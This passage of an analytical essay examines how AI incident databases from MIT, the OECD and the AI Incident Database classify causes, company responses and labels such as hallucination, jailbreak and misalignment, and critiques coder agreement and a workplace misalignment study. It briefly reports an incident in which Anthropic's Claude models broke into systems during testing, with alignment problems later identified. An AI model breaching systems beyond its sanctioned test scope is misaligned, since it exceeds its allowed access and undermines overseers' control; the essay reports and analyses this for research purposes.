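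The tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarises the reports and assigns the type of risk and its cause. It then rates the severity of the harm without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had contributed to wrong ratings.

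MIT's scheme has a field for the main cause, with the options "AI", "human" and "other". In July 2026, the AI Incident Database page that displays the results listed 699 of 988 incidents (71%) under "AI". The definition of "AI" covers "decisions or actions made by the AI system itself", which is the kind of attribution that Brookings warns about. The definition of "human" includes choosing poor training data. If the bleach answer came from a home-repair forum in the training data, a coder could justify either "AI" or "human".

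According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents attributed to humans has risen every year since 2021. Incidents involving generated images, voices and video have also increased sharply, and many of the humans in those cases are probably scammers, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that incident coders have begun to hold companies responsible.

The AI Incident Database guide, the OECD entry on Anthropic and MIT's published categories have no field for the team that made a repair. The guide lists six types of response, from containment to changes in governance, and editors are expected to name the organisation that acted. They can record that a system was suspended, which the guide gives as an example of containment, but not whether product or security staff suspended it. Such a field would stay mostly empty anyway, because news reports rarely name a team.

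### How well coders agree

People who read the same reports often classify them differently. According to the AI Incident Database, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had two annotators independently apply its scheme for classifying harm to each incident before peer review. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but didn't eliminate them, partly because the annotators had different personal and cultural experiences.

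MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) puts numbers on the problem. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified ten incidents. For ratings on a scale, MIT measured their agreement with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The measure squares the gap between two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act but only 0.31 on the severity of harm, which means their disagreement on severity was 69% of what chance would produce.

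Four of the eight language models that MIT tested did worse than chance at matching the reviewers' agreed answers on EU risk levels. After MIT clarified the instructions, the best model, Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five sets of categories. But MIT wrote the clarifications after studying errors on the same ten incidents, and for several categories one incident moves the score by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back.

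Agreement also says little about whether a cause is correct. If every article repeats a company's first explanation, careful coders will all record it.

### Responses that mostly weren't responses

Since 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident, which should help readers find remedies. The definition at the time required an official public response from the system's alleged developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025 and found 163 tagged reports covering 48 incidents. After reading these reports, they concluded that 97% didn't meet the definition.

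Some tagged responses contained only a company's comment to a journalist or regulator. Many others recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done. One case, in which students at a New Jersey high school had circulated fake nude images of their classmates, had 21 tagged responses. They described how parents pressed the school to act and how legislators then took up the issue.

The paper gives two totals for the official responses, 5 out of 64 reports in the results section and 5 out of 163 in the discussion. Only the second fits the 97% that failed the definition, since 5 out of 64 would leave 92%. The paper doesn't explain where the 64 comes from.

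Incidents were no more likely to have a tagged response when the responsible party was known. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents where neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the total, but 29% of those with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes, and Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because they had no company to pursue. Richards and colleagues also found no response from large developers when another business had deployed their language model. This was the situation in the bleach case, so the company that trained the model might not make a public statement.

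According to the paper, the database isn't a representative sample. Its reports are almost all in English, and a few contributors supplied many of them. The tags probably miss some official statements. For example, Google's 2024 post about AI Overviews isn't among the official responses that the paper describes. The low count makes the database a poor record of remedies, but it doesn't mean that companies rarely explain themselves.

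The editors have since widened the definition of a response to any concrete action taken because of an incident, whether by a company, court, regulator or victim. This matches what they were already tagging, but it makes the number of responses an even less useful measure of what developers did.

### An entry written after the diagnosis changed

On 31 August, Anthropic added two alignment problems to its original account, which had described an operational failure. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an OECD database entry dated the next day, attributes the harm to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)" and mentions neither problem.

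Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the breaches, so the entry isn't wrong. But it lists the remedies announced on 31 August with only the earlier part of the diagnosis. A reader would conclude that Anthropic overhauled its safety work because someone had set up a test badly.

The monitor's method probably explains much of this. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as it stood in 2025, the monitor uses language models to determine which news events count as incidents. Another model then writes the title, summary and categories from three articles in highly ranked outlets. If those articles led with the misconfiguration, the entry would too. "Malfunction" may have come from the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. A model asked to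 justify the classification would have had that word in its input.

The entry's automatic coding contains at least one clearer mistake, listing the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection" although Claude was trying to break into systems.

Under that method, nobody revises a summary later. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and it is likely to group any later ones as a separate event. Anthropic's full assessment, which added a fourth breach, came out eight days after the date of the OECD entry. Unless the OECD has changed its procedure, the original entry will still describe three breaches caused by misconfiguration between April and July.

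The AI Incident Database is more flexible. Its editors should rewrite a description if new information changes "the essential event, harm, or AI mechanism", and they can put other developments in a note. One editor could reasonably decide that the evidence of biased reasoning changed the mechanism, while another might leave the description alone because the same models had still broken into the same systems. Either way, a researcher who wants to know what a company believed at a particular time needs the original statements.

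### The nearest thing to a count

No database has a field for all four labels, but MIT's categories roughly match some of them. The counts below are from the July 2026 page.

| Label | Nearest category | Incidents out of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | False or misleading information | 105 |
| Jailbreak | Part of "Privacy and security" | At most 76 |
| Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | At most 8 |
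| Persona drift | None | Unknown |

The page doesn't show a figure for misalignment, but its other figures imply a maximum of eight incidents. The group that includes misalignment has 261 incidents, of which 253 are under "lack of capability or robustness". Misalignment and three other categories share the rest.

These figures are rough substitutes. "False or misleading information" can include errors by systems that aren't language models, and a coder might put an invented legal citation under lack of capability instead. The figure for jailbreaks includes ordinary privacy leaks and leaves out any jailbreak that a coder filed under malicious use. Persona drift could end up under toxic content, overreliance or lack of capability, depending on what the chatbot said and to whom.

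The date is also misleading, because the database held 962 incidents in March 2025, so the 988 that MIT had classified probably stop at around that spring. If so, they include neither Grok's "MechaHitler" posts nor the test breaches. By the end of July 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1,618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

Charlotin's list gives dated counts for hallucination, but only for court decisions, and it counts each decision separately. Paeth and colleagues note that even a small chance of hallucination can affect thousands of users of a popular chatbot, so the editors of a general database have to decide whether repeated failures are one incident or many. That choice could affect a label's total more than any change in the models.

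### How 84% of workplace incidents became "misaligned"

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, presented June 2026) attributes 179 of 214 workplace incidents from the same database, or 83.6%, to misaligned AI. Under MIT's categories, fewer than 1% of incidents could count as misalignment. The two sets of incidents differ, but most of the gap comes from how misalignment is defined.

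De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call an AI system misaligned if it does a task with traits that workers wouldn't have wanted. They asked 202 workers to choose between 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as basic or precise, imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable, for tasks the workers knew well. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to assess, from news reports on each incident, whether the system showed the unwanted trait in each pair and whether the opposite trait would have prevented the incident. If both were true, they counted the misalignment as a cause.

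An invented legal citation counts as misalignment under this test because the tool was "imaginative" when lawyers wanted it to be "practical". In the legal sector, 97% of incidents were classed as misaligned. Across all sectors, the most common mismatch was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", a description that could fit almost any wrong answer.

One mismatch was enough, and each task offered 12 chances to find one. Suppose that each pair had a 14% chance of showing a mismatch that counted as a cause, independently of the others. The chance of at least one would be

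1 − 0.86<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.84.

This shows how a broad test can classify most incidents as misaligned even if no single trait explains many of them. It doesn't reproduce the study's result, because the real pairs aren't independent and some incidents involved several tasks.

When the researchers checked GPT-5's work on the traits, two of them agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87 and with the model at 0.90. But they were reviewing answers the model had already given, which tends to raise agreement. High agreement also shows only that people can apply the definition consistently. The researchers acknowledge that their counterfactual questions can't establish causes the way an experiment would.

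The claim about who was responsible is weaker. The paper attributes about 74% of the misaligned tasks to developers, though its counts (293 out of 378) come to 78%. The researchers asked 197 American developers which traits they would prefer for each task, and treated any mismatch with the workers' preferences as a design decision. The developers surveyed hadn't necessarily built any of the systems involved, so their answers are indirect evidence of what the actual developers intended.

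The definition is still legitimate. Researchers who study how people use computers have long asked whether systems fit their users' needs, and the study found useful patterns. In one case, an Amazon system dismissed delivery drivers largely on punctuality data, with little human review. Human resources staff had said they wanted such systems to be explainable, but these were built to be fast. The researchers propose involving workers in design from the start, through workshops and repeated feedback, which is mostly work for a product team and its managers. Someone who saw only the headline figure might send the problem to alignment researchers, who could retrain a model but couldn't make Amazon review its dismissals.

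### A study that could count the labels

A useful count would start with a fixed list of incidents and every article, company statement and complaint about each one. Coders would record when each of the four labels first appeared and whether a company, a reporter or a quoted expert used it. They would have to check the context, since "jailbreak" can refer to a phone and "hallucination" to an illness. The results should be shares of all coverage in each month, because AI coverage has grown so much that raw counts of almost any label would rise.

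To study how incidents were routed for repair, a second group of coders would record the first repair, its date and any team the company named. They would work from copies with the labels blacked out, so that seeing "jailbreak" couldn't lead them to guess that the trust and safety team handled the incident. The researchers could then check whether the label came before the repair, and whether incidents with similar facts but different labels led to different repairs. Two people should code every incident, given how much MIT's reviewers disagreed after reading the same reports.

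Language models could do much of the first job cheaply. The second would require access to internal tickets, or a rule that developers name the responsible team when they report an incident.
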